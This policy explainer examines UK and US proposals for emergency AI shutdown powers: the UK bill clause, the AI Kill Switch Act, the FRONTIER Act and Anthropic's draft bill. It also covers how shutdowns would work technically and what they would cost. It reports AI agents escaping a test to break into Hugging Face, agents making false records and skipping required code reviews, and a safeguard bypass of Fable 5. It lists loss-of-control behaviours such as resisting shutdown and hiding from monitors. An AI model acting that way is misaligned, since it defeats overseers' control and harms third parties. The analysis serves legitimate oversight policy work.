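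The figures only modestly support Smith's argument. Britain had no general AI law when companies were delaying those releases, so other rules or commercial reasons may explain the delays. The EU's higher figure is consistent with his argument, but it is only four percentage points higher, and a power to investigate serious incidents is a much lighter burden than the EU's AI Act. Developers would have more reason to stay away if British officials could demand tests at any time, so the definitions matter a great deal.

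### Making law at the last stage

Smith also objected to the timing. She wrote on Saturday 24 October that the following Monday was likely to be the only real chance to examine the clause. MPs did get another chance in November, when they debated the Lords' changes. But such debates are usually short, and MPs had already finished examining the bill line by line in February.

The dates in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* support her complaint. Outside organisations and experts sent the Commons committee more than 30 written submissions, all in February. The Lords Constitution Committee reported on the bill on 1 July. The Delegated Powers Committee, which checks whether bills let ministers make too much law by regulation, reported on 21 July. None of them could have considered a clause that the government tabled in October, although it is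 the kind of clause that the Delegated Powers Committee is meant to check.

Ministers can fairly reply that a clause based on the July attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare breach, which OpenAI disclosed in September, could not have gone to the committee in February. Waiting for another bill might have taken a year or more, while agents became more capable. Leaving the details to regulations also gives the government time to consult the people who would have to follow them, and makes the definitions easier to update as the technology changes.

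That defence would be more convincing if ministers could explain clearly what they wanted the power for. In the Commons debate in late November, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, asked for an example of what the clause would cover. According to Miller, the minister replied that he might have to write to her. An obvious example would seem to be an agent that escapes from a test and breaks into a hospital's supplier. The minister's poor answer doesn't make the law a bad one, but it suggests that the government had not decided how far the clause should go.

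Parliament should get another chance when ministers produce the regulations, but it can normally only accept or reject regulations, not amend them. An MP who supports investigating escaped agents but thinks the definition of an agent is too wide would have to accept or reject the regulations as a whole.

### The bill in December 2026

The bill is due back in the Lords on 7 December. Both Houses must agree on the same text before it can receive Royal Assent (the King's formal approval) and become law. The Commons appears to have kept the AI-agent clause, since Miller, writing after the November debate, describes it as part of the bill.

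Agreement could come quickly, but the data-centre duties and the AI-agent clause would depend on further regulations. If an AI agent attacked a British water company this winter, ministers would probably still have to rely on the Civil Contingencies Act, the ordinary courts and the cooperation of the companies involved.

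## What has the United States ordered and proposed?

Congress has not passed a law for AI emergencies. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to show the government new models before releasing them. On 23 July members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let officials stop a model. Anthropic has since circulated a draft bill under which only a judge could stop a model.

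### The executive order

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) places compulsory duties only on federal agencies. An executive order binds the departments that the president runs, but it can bind companies only where an existing law gives the president power over them. CISA had 30 days to issue directives speeding up the defence of civilian federal computers. In the same period, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA had to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, which companies can choose to join. The NSA's director must use secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The attorney general must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

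The reviews are voluntary. A developer that takes part can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier version allowed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The order states that nothing in its section on models authorises compulsory licensing or approval. A developer could therefore give the NSA access to a model for 30 days, learn that it is very good at attacking power grids, and still release it the next day.

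Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the reviews work. In August the White House shared an outline of the scheme with a few technology companies but did not publish the details, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. More than two dozen AI safety advocates asked for the details, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for government records.

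Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a compulsory power under another law. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic halted access to two models on 12 June because of American export controls and restored it on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restrictions. The models were Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the concern was their hacking ability, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

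This is probably the closest the United States has come to issuing a shutdown order. It does not contradict the executive order, which disclaims new licensing powers but leaves other laws unchanged. But Congress wrote export law to control which foreigners get American technology, so it is poorly suited to stopping an American customer's agent from attacking an American water company. Lieu's office complained that the Commerce Department had to use export law "awkwardly".

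### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a bill from the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give the government a clearer power. The company would carry out any order itself, and the Department of Homeland Security would have no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

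The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at current American cloud prices. A company would have duties under the Act if it operates such a system, or a product containing one, and offers it to others, for example as a hosted service. The duties would apply only if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Homeland Security Secretary, acting through CISA's director, would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year.

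The revenue test is based on past revenue, so a lawyer could argue that the Act does not yet apply to a model released this month because it earned nothing last year. A developer that publishes an open-weight model without hosting it would have no duties, but a company that earned enough from hosting the same model would. Amazon and Google might have duties for the Anthropic models they sell.

The Act would not apply to companies merely because they run data centres. At Abilene, it would apply to OpenAI but not to Crusoe, which is the landlord, or to Oracle if it only rents out the machines. If OpenAI could not stop its own model, the Secretary could not use the Act to make Crusoe cut the power.

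### What developers would have to be able to do

Within 90 days of the Act becoming law, the Secretary would have to make rules requiring each company to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop the model answering requests;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

The ability to suspend one account would have been most useful in the water company's case, because it would have stopped the attacker without affecting anyone else. The Act does not mention training. "Shut down" might include stopping a training run, but the other abilities all concern models already in use.

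Lieu's office announced that the Act would establish a graduated response, from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown, but the text requires the Secretary only to consider making companies prepare for gradual steps. These would apply when there is evidence of a credible risk. The first is throttling: slowing the model's answers, limiting users' access or giving the model less computing power. A company could then disable one capability, suspend the system or shut it down. It could also move work that depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version, which might keep a hospital's scan-reading service running while the newest model was off.

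When writing these rules, the Secretary must also consider whether such steps could disrupt critical infrastructure. The part of the Act on emergency orders requires only that the action be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. If hospitals depended on the model, the company would therefore have to argue that this made a shutdown disproportionate.

### Four kinds of incident

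The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, which kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
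- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the Act calls a "loss-of-control scenario". Examples include changing safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Only the second requires any harm. The incident at HelmGuard, in which agents skipped required code reviews, would arguably have fallen under the fourth if the agents ran on a covered model. A large developer might see such events every week and would have to report each one within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The Secretary could also issue an order over any of them, limited mainly by the requirement that the order be proportionate.

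It is less clear whether deliberate misuse counts. If a criminal tells an agent to attack a water company, the agent is doing what its user intended. But the Act elsewhere refers to "each operator or user", which suggests that a user is not an operator. On that reading, the attack would count because neither the developer nor the operator intended it.

### The order, the fines and the appeal

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, tell users where possible how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. Officials must then verify the company's compliance, for example by inspecting the site. The Secretary must report to Congress, but the Act sets no deadline for the report and no expiry date for the order.

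The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. It could presumably do so immediately and ask the judges to suspend the order, but the Act sets no deadline for their decision.

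A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the Act's ordinary rules, or $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders. The larger fine is nearly 15 times the average daily revenue of a company that only just meets the $500 million threshold. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, it is about 15% of daily revenue, which might not deter a developer that thought the order was wrong. The Secretary can impose a fine only after a hearing, but can also ask the attorney general to seek a court injunction.

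The Act also excuses a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is sensible for a faulty log. But if a developer received an order and found that its shutdown system did not work, it might avoid a fine by repairing the system three weeks later. Regular tests would reveal such a defect sooner, but the Act does not expressly require them.

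### Would it have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

Lieu's office gave the break-in at Hugging Face as a reason for the bill. The text it published is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, so the drafters almost certainly did not have OpenAI's account in mind. The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had said the break-in occurred "during an internal evaluation", and asked whether the bill would cover it.

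The argument for including the break-in is that the agents had left the test. The Act defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's production machines were outside any environment OpenAI controlled. It would also be odd if an AI developer could avoid an order because the agent that attacked a third party had started in a poorly contained test.

OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the Act does not define or require to be controlled. The evaluation was still running when the agents attacked Hugging Face, and they did so to do well in it. The narrower reading of the exclusion fits the Act's purpose better, but an official who had to decide overnight could not be sure that a court would agree. Congress could remove this doubt by excluding only events whose effects stay inside the test environment.

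Even on the first reading, the break-in would have to fit one of the four kinds of incident. It killed nobody, and nobody has reported damage near $100 million. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described it as a system that "was directed to do something, and then did it". If he is right, there was no unintended goal. His description seems too generous to OpenAI, which had directed the agents to attack the programs in the test, not another company. The false records some agents made might also count as concealment.

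The unreleased model behind most of the agents probably cost enough to be covered technology, but the Act's duties apply to companies that offer "such technology" to others. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had duties for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, but not for the unreleased model.

An order would have come too late to stop the attack in any case. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own tests until 20 July, so its report would have been due by 4 August. Hugging Face had ended the attack long before, and until 20 July the Secretary would not have known which company to order to act. An order could still have helped with the clean-up, because inspectors checking compliance might have found the version of the model that OpenAI overlooked until 29 July.

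The other case that Lieu's office cited fits the Act even less well. Commerce restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of what they could do. Homeland Security could not have used the Act against them unless one of the four kinds of incident had already occurred. The same is true of a model that has not yet done anything wrong, even if tests suggest it could attack the grid.

### The FRONTIER Act

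The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the main AI safety bill before Congress, mostly concerns prevention and would let the government act before an incident. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on the same day as Lieu's bill. Large developers would have to publish safety plans, pay for yearly audits and report serious incidents. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

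The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. Unlike Lieu's bill, it therefore clearly covers models still in training or used only by their developer. The Secretary must first find an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

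In an emergency the Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without warning the developer if there is no time. This order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and Commerce must hold it and decide within another 30 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding. Disobeying an order can bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and wilful disobedience can bring up to 10 years in prison.

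An order would also bind anyone who knows about it and acts "in concert" with the developer. This would probably include a cloud company that kept running a suspended model after receiving a copy of the order, which would give Commerce indirect power over the company's data centres. The order would also cover modified versions of the model, though a foreign thief with a stolen copy would presumably ignore it.

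*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, argues that the power is also narrow because the government could act only on very large risks, even though a model breaking out of its test would count as a reportable loss of control. To act on the Hugging Face break-in, for example, Commerce would have had to show that mass injury or a billion dollars of damage was a real prospect. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verifiers and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems earlier.

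The FRONTIER Act would also be the only law under which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could not use export law for that purpose again. If Congress also passed Lieu's bill, Homeland Security could probably still act on a minor incident, but a developer could challenge a Homeland Security order based on a catastrophic risk, because the FRONTIER Act reserves such orders to Commerce.

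### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own bill. The draft sets a similar threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

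The main difference is that Commerce could not halt a model itself, even after finding an imminent risk. It would have to ask a federal district judge in Washington to do so, and no other agency could act on its own, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Outside evaluators would register with Commerce rather than need a licence, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

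Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA. Anthropic stands to benefit from limits on a power that the government had used against it four months earlier. But the FRONTIER Act would also prevent a repeat of the export restrictions, so Anthropic is not alone in seeking such limits.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
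|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland Security Secretary | Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| What they must find | A covered incident has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk | An imminent risk of about the same size |
| Does it reach unreleased models? | Doubtful | Yes | Probably |
| When can a court first look at it? | As soon as the company asks | After a final order, except for constitutional claims | Before any suspension |
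| Status in early December 2026 | In committee | In committee, with changes under way | Not known to have a sponsor |

### Order first or court first?

The case for acting before a judge rules is speed. Even if a judge will rule overnight, government lawyers must first gather evidence and explain it to a judge who may never have dealt with an AI system. An attack like the one on Hugging Face can grow a great deal in that time. If the evidence is uncertain, as it was for most of July, the judge may reasonably refuse.

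Requiring officials to persuade a judge first protects companies against mistakes and misuse of the power. A minister or secretary who has fallen out with a developer might be quicker than a judge to find a risk imminent. According to CNA, the administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, so the company has reason to want an independent check of the evidence.

The FRONTIER Act offers the least protection of this kind in the first weeks. A court could not suspend a provisional order, however weak the evidence, unless the developer had a constitutional claim. If Commerce let the order lapse after 45 days without making it final, a court might never rule on the evidence. Commerce itself would hold the developer's hearing, though it would have to disclose its evidence and justify the order.

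The case for letting officials switch off a model before a judge decides is stronger when mistaken orders are reviewed quickly. Suppose a judge takes *T* hours to decide and is always right, officials acting alone are right half the time, and a mistaken order lasts *D* hours. Acting before the judge decides is then better if the model does more than 1 + *D*/*T* times as much harm per hour as switching it off would.

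If the judge takes 12 hours and a mistaken order lasts seven days, the longest that Lieu's bill allows for reconsideration, acting first is justified only if the model does more than 15 times as much harm per hour as the shutdown. That threshold rises to 91 times if the mistake lasts 45 days, and falls to three times if a court could correct it within a day. An attack spreading through many hospitals might justify acting first even with the slowest review, but few lesser emergencies would. Real judges also make mistakes, and if officials are right more than half the time, the case for acting first is stronger.

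Congress could combine the two designs by letting officials act at once but making the order lapse after 72 hours unless a judge confirms it. On the same assumptions, the figure would be seven. The judge would also not have to decide on the first night, when the evidence is weakest.

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft would apply in many smaller emergencies, so who decides would make no difference in those cases. For example, low water pressure in part of one city is unlikely to seriously injure 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. Lieu's bill could cover it, because three of its four kinds of incident require no harm.

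### What could become law?

The executive order is in force. Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. He wants Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November elections and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. Bills not passed by then expire, and their sponsors must introduce them again.

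Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). But the sponsors have not yet settled how the bill would treat state laws. The version introduced in July would stop states from adding their own rules on developers' risk disclosures, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws this version targets. On 19 November Trahan outlined a new version that would leave stricter state laws in place, but she had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

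Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had argued that Congress should do this only if the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own proposals. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were also working on a bill about catastrophic risks. In September, Semafor described it as the only bill with a real chance before 2027. The senators had not published its text by then.

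Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lieu will join the House leadership in January, which should help his bill if he has to reintroduce it. Trump could still veto the bill, and Democrats would need Republican votes to override him.

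## Would a shutdown order work, and what would it cost?

The British and American proposals deal mainly with who may order a shutdown and on what grounds. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, argue that current American proposals neglect how to carry out an order. An order is useful only if it stops the harmful activity in time and leaves most other things running. Whether it does both depends heavily on where officials intervene.

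### Six places to stop an AI system

In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, Thierry Poibeau of France's national research centre says the image of a single button that switches off AI is misleading. Officials would have to choose among several points of control. The times below are rough estimates for a cooperative company that already knows what to look for.

| What officials stop | Who can act | How quickly | What else stops | What continues |
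|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account | The AI developer or the cloud company | Minutes | The customer's legitimate work on that account | Everyone else's accounts, and instructions the agent has already sent |
| One model | The developer, and cloud companies that resell it | Hours | Every other customer's use of the model | Other models, and copies that other people hold |
| One customer's servers | The cloud company, or the landlord if it knows which machines | Minutes to hours | Everything the customer runs there, such as its website or payroll | The customer's servers at other sites |
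| A whole data centre | The landlord | Hours for an orderly shutdown | Every tenant's services, possibly including hospital records | The same model at other sites |
| A network link | The telecoms company or the landlord | Minutes for one link, longer for every route into a site | All other traffic on the link | Computing inside the building, including training |
| A region's internet | Every network company serving the region | Hours to days | Card payments, many phone calls, remote control of utilities | Computers that need no connection, and some satellite and private links |

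Suspending an account causes the least disruption, so it is usually the best first step. Closing the whole data centre makes sense only if nobody can identify the machines responsible, or if the company that could identify them refuses to help. Whichever step officials take, an AI system with copies or access elsewhere may continue operating from there.

An AI agent also has two parts, which may be in different places. A program takes the actions, often on the customer's own machines, and a model in a data centre decides what the program should do next. According to Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch*, the NCSC advised in August 2026 that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the link between the program and the model, as well as stopping the program. Even a successful stop doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If it has sent a payment instruction to another system,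 the payment may still go through.

Staff also have to know which program is at fault. In August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, bought and sold shares uncontrollably for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $400 million. Engineers tried to fix the problem by removing new code from the servers where it was working properly, which produced more faulty orders. An official telephoning a cloud company would know far less than Knight, which controlled all the servers involved and employed the people who had written the software.

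### When Washington stopped a model

The best evidence on stopping a whole model is the export-control order that the American government sent to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time, and the company began removing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same day. So a government can stop a model quickly if the developer hosts it and obeys.

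The order covered only foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's own staff. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company cut off everyone's access, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* notes that Britain lost both models without warning.

Anthropic's other models kept working, which must have limited the damage, but customers first had to find every program that used the suspended ones. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggested looking in internal tools, sales platforms and code-management systems, and checking whether any switched automatically to the newest model. According to McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026), the suspension lasted 19 days, and businesses in Europe and the Asia-Pacific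 region had no recourse. There seem to be no good public figures for what it cost them.

The order may also have prevented very little. It followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. In one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave that task to eight other models, and all of them succeeded, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. If that is right, an attacker who lost Fable 5 could have used another model.

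Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and officials may have had other evidence, since their letter gave no details. Researchers at the Commerce Department agreed that the model's safeguards were very strong, but they did not necessarily think the order was a mistake. The pressure led to a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also stops harmless coding requests more often. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

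### Why not cut the power?

Officials who distrust a company's software might prefer to cut off its electricity. Colgan and colleagues put this last on a ladder of six responses because it is the least precise and the most costly. It may not work, since batteries and generators kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. To stop the generators as well, officials would need the operator's staff or their own people in the building. Staff willing to help with that could usually stop the right servers instead.

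Cutting the power may also destroy evidence. A server's working memory holds running programs, their open connections and often the keys to encrypted disks, and almost all of this disappears soon after the power goes off. If staff instead revoke the agent's access and disconnect the machine from the network, they can copy the memory before they stop the program. The copy may show who instructed the agent and which other machines it was using. Without it, officials may struggle to tell misuse from loss of control, or to find out whether the attack is over.

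Suddenly cutting the power can also damage files, and switching off several large sites at once could disturb the grid. A shutdown could still be the right choice if an AI agent were wrecking a hospital's systems and nobody could isolate the agent.

Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. In their example, a mid-sized firm adapts a developer's model and runs it as an agent in a shared data centre. The agent gets into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and the developer has no control over the servers. Even in this case, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power quickly. If the companies refused to act, the government would realistically have to go to court.

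### Cutting off the internet, and RAND's extreme options

Governments have a fair amount of experience shutting down the internet, mostly to control people. On 28 January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt ordered its internet providers to disconnect the country. The shutdown lasted five days, and the OECD put the direct cost at about $90 million. Egypt had only a few large providers to deal with, but one that served the stock exchange stayed connected for three days after the others disconnected, and some Egyptians dialled foreign providers over ordinary phone lines. The protests continued, and President Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

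A worldwide shutdown would be much harder. In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three options the United States could use alone and at short notice if an AI had spread around the world and threatened the survival of the government or of humanity. He found all three poor.

**Nuclear explosions in space** would send out electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. But each explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, spaced out in time. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, so the computers in a data centre might survive while the power grid outside failed. Other nuclear powers would probably mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. The pulses might also destroy equipment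 that people needed to fight the AI.

The global internet has no central off switch. The United States could try to make the largest network companies stop directing traffic, but most of them are probably based elsewhere. It has more influence over the domain name system, the directory that turns names into addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its top level have their headquarters there. But other networks keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would probably work for about another day. Physically disconnecting more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables would be impossible in the time available. A shutdown would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

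**Releasing other AI tools.** One kind of tool would compete with the rogue AI for computing power, and another would find and delete it. Vermeer thinks these are relatively more likely to work, but they are speculative and could also escape control.

Vermeer concludes that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning with partners in advance. His study is preliminary and deliberately excludes local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which he thinks would probably be better if officials could identify the target. The study is a good reason not to rely on a global off switch, but it is not evidence against suspending an account or a model.

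### How sure should a minister be?

A minister will rarely be certain that a threat is real. Let *p* be the chance that it is, *s* the share of the harm that an order would prevent, *H* the total harm and *C* the cost of the order. The order is worth giving if

*p* × *s* × *H* > *C*

which means that *p* has to be greater than *C* / (*s* × *H*).

Suppose that closing a data centre for ten hours would cost the people who depend on it a total of £200 million, and that the suspected attack would do £10 billion of harm. If the closure would prevent half of that harm, it would save £5 billion in a real attack, so a 4% chance that the attack is real is enough to justify it. If most of the damage is already done and the closure would prevent only 5% of the total, it would save £500 million, and the minister should be at least 40% sure that the attack is real before ordering it.

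A minister who gave 25 shutdown orders, each on a 4% chance of a real attack, would expect 24 false alarms, costing £4.8 billion in total, and one order that stopped a real attack. That cost is justified if the estimates are right, but the minister might be forced out of office after only a few false alarms.

The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose that at midnight there is a 10% chance that the threat is real, and half the harm is still preventable. Acting then would gain £300 million on average, after subtracting the cost of the closure. If officials instead investigated until noon, they would have a one-in-six chance of becoming 60% sure that the threat was real, and would otherwise rule it out. By noon the closure would prevent only 5% of the harm, so waiting would gain only about £17 million on average. If the attack were spreading slowly and half the harm were still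 preventable at noon, waiting would be better, gaining about £467 million on average.

The formula also compares the order with doing nothing, when the real alternative is often a narrower order. Suppose suspending one account would prevent 30% of the harm for £1 million, and closing the whole data centre would prevent another 20% for another £199 million. The minister should then be about 10% sure, rather than 4%, before ordering the closure.

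The cost also depends on how long the order lasts. At the same £20 million an hour, a closure as long as the Fable 5 suspension would cost about £9.1 billion, more than the £5 billion it could save even if the threat were real. This strengthens the case for orders that lapse after a few days.

Some harms are hard to express in pounds. Closing the data centre might delay operations and cause deaths, while the attack might mostly cost banks money. A false alarm may also make companies slower to obey the next order. And nobody can estimate *p* precisely during an emergency. The calculation is still useful because it shows which disagreements matter. If the threshold is 4%, officials don't need to settle whether the chance is 10% or 20%.

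### False alarms and late orders

Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that a kill switch could do economic harm if officials used it too aggressively or without clear standards, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. According to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein made a similar complaint about the June order, arguing that the American government has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent rules for using it.

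Clearer standards would help, and Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for judging how serious it is when somebody gets round a model's safeguards. The draft has four criteria: how much the technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack and how easily others could find it. Amazon's June finding would presumably score low on the first. Companies that sell models have an interest in how these cases are judged, so a government would want to check the scale before relying on it.

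Stock exchanges limit the harm from false alarms by keeping trading halts short. For most of the trading day, a 7% fall in a main share index halts trading on American exchanges for 15 minutes, after which it resumes automatically. This happened four times in March 2020. But China had to abandon a similar rule within days of introducing it in January 2016, apparently because investors rushed to sell before the halt. A criminal who knew the exact threshold for a shutdown order could also try to stay just below it, so officials need some room for judgement.

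Critics also say an order would usually come too late. Nik Kairinos, the chief executive of RAIDS AI, said that by the time anyone needs to switch a system off entirely, "the warning signs have already been missed" (TechRound). He is probably right about most cases, as OpenAI's timeline for the Hugging Face attack suggests. But a late order that prevented only the last 5% of a £10 billion loss would still save £500 million. The risk of being too late is a better argument for acting early and narrowly, for instance by suspending an account on modest evidence, than for having no power at all.

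### When essential services depend on the system

An AI shutdown could work as ordered and still leave essential needs unmet. When an earthquake struck Japan in March 2011, the three reactors running at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant shut down automatically, as they should have. Their fuel still gave off heat, and all three melted down after the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling. Similarly, a hospital that lost its scan-reading AI would still have patients arriving who needed their scans read.

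Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, expects this problem to grow, because cutting off AI's computing power will stop more legitimate activity as more institutions build AI into their work. He called the costs "enormous", according to NDTV. In the formula, if dependence doubles the cost of the order to £400 million, the threshold rises from 4% to 8%. Eventually, the order could hardly ever be worth its cost, even if a government has the legal power to issue it.

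The main remedy is to prepare substitutes before an emergency. Alex Szabo of TeakCharge, quoted by McCann, advises companies to write a second model into their contracts. That works if the order stops only one model, as in June, but not if it closes a data centre that runs both. According to ITPro, smaller companies are more exposed because they can less easily afford a range of models. The government could require operators of services such as hospitals and water supply to show that they can manage without any AI for a day or two. This would be expensive, but it would also protect them against ordinary outages.

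### Who else could use the switch?

A shutdown mechanism is an attractive target for hackers. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) notes that building one into an AI system's software could make the system more vulnerable. In a similar case in 2017, hackers got into the emergency shutdown controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They accidentally triggered a shutdown, which led investigators to them. Without that mistake, they might have been able to disable the plant's protection against explosions and toxic leaks.

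If a government could switch off every large data centre remotely, an attacker who took over that system could do the same, and might do more damage than the attack it was built to stop. It is much safer for an official to phone a known person at the company, who checks the order and asks a colleague to approve it, though this might take ten minutes longer. An attacker who has stolen an administrator's password can often stop a company's servers anyway, so a switch limited to one company's machines adds less danger than a national one.

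The government might also misuse the power to order a shutdown. Critics of the AI Kill Switch Act worry that the Trump administration, which has called Anthropic "radical left", could use it as a political weapon, according to The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch*.

Internet shutdowns give this worry some support. Iraq and Algeria have cut off the internet to prevent cheating in school exams, which is not a national emergency. India cut off the internet in Jammu and Kashmir in August 2019. The following January its Supreme Court ruled that the government must publish such orders and could not suspend the internet indefinitely, but high-speed mobile service did not fully return until February 2021. The comparison is imperfect, because those governments wanted to silence people or stop them organising, and suspending one AI model would do much less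 of either. Still, Kashmir shows that restrictions can last long after a court sets sensible limits on them.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require developers to have a shutdown mechanism but would let them decide when to use it, according to NDTV Profit's *AI 'Kill Switch'*. Leaving the decision to companies prevents political abuse, but a company may hesitate to turn off a product that earns billions. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* describes a related dilemma, that a shutdown power can be used as a weapon if too few people hold it and is useless in an emergency if too many share it.

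The risk of abuse remains even without a dedicated shutdown power, because the American government stopped two models without one. A law with a published standard, a short time limit and quick review by a judge would probably restrain officials more than the present arrangement does. Anthropic objected to the June order but said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process.

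### False reassurance

Having a kill switch may make ministers worry less about the dangers it is meant to address. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cite polling in which 86% of the public supported a compulsory off switch, according to The Next Web. Such a popular measure could draw attention away from routine work such as monitoring agents and replacing factory-set passwords. Gulf News warns that a screen showing that an agent has stopped can also falsely reassure operators, because other systems may still be carrying out its instructions.

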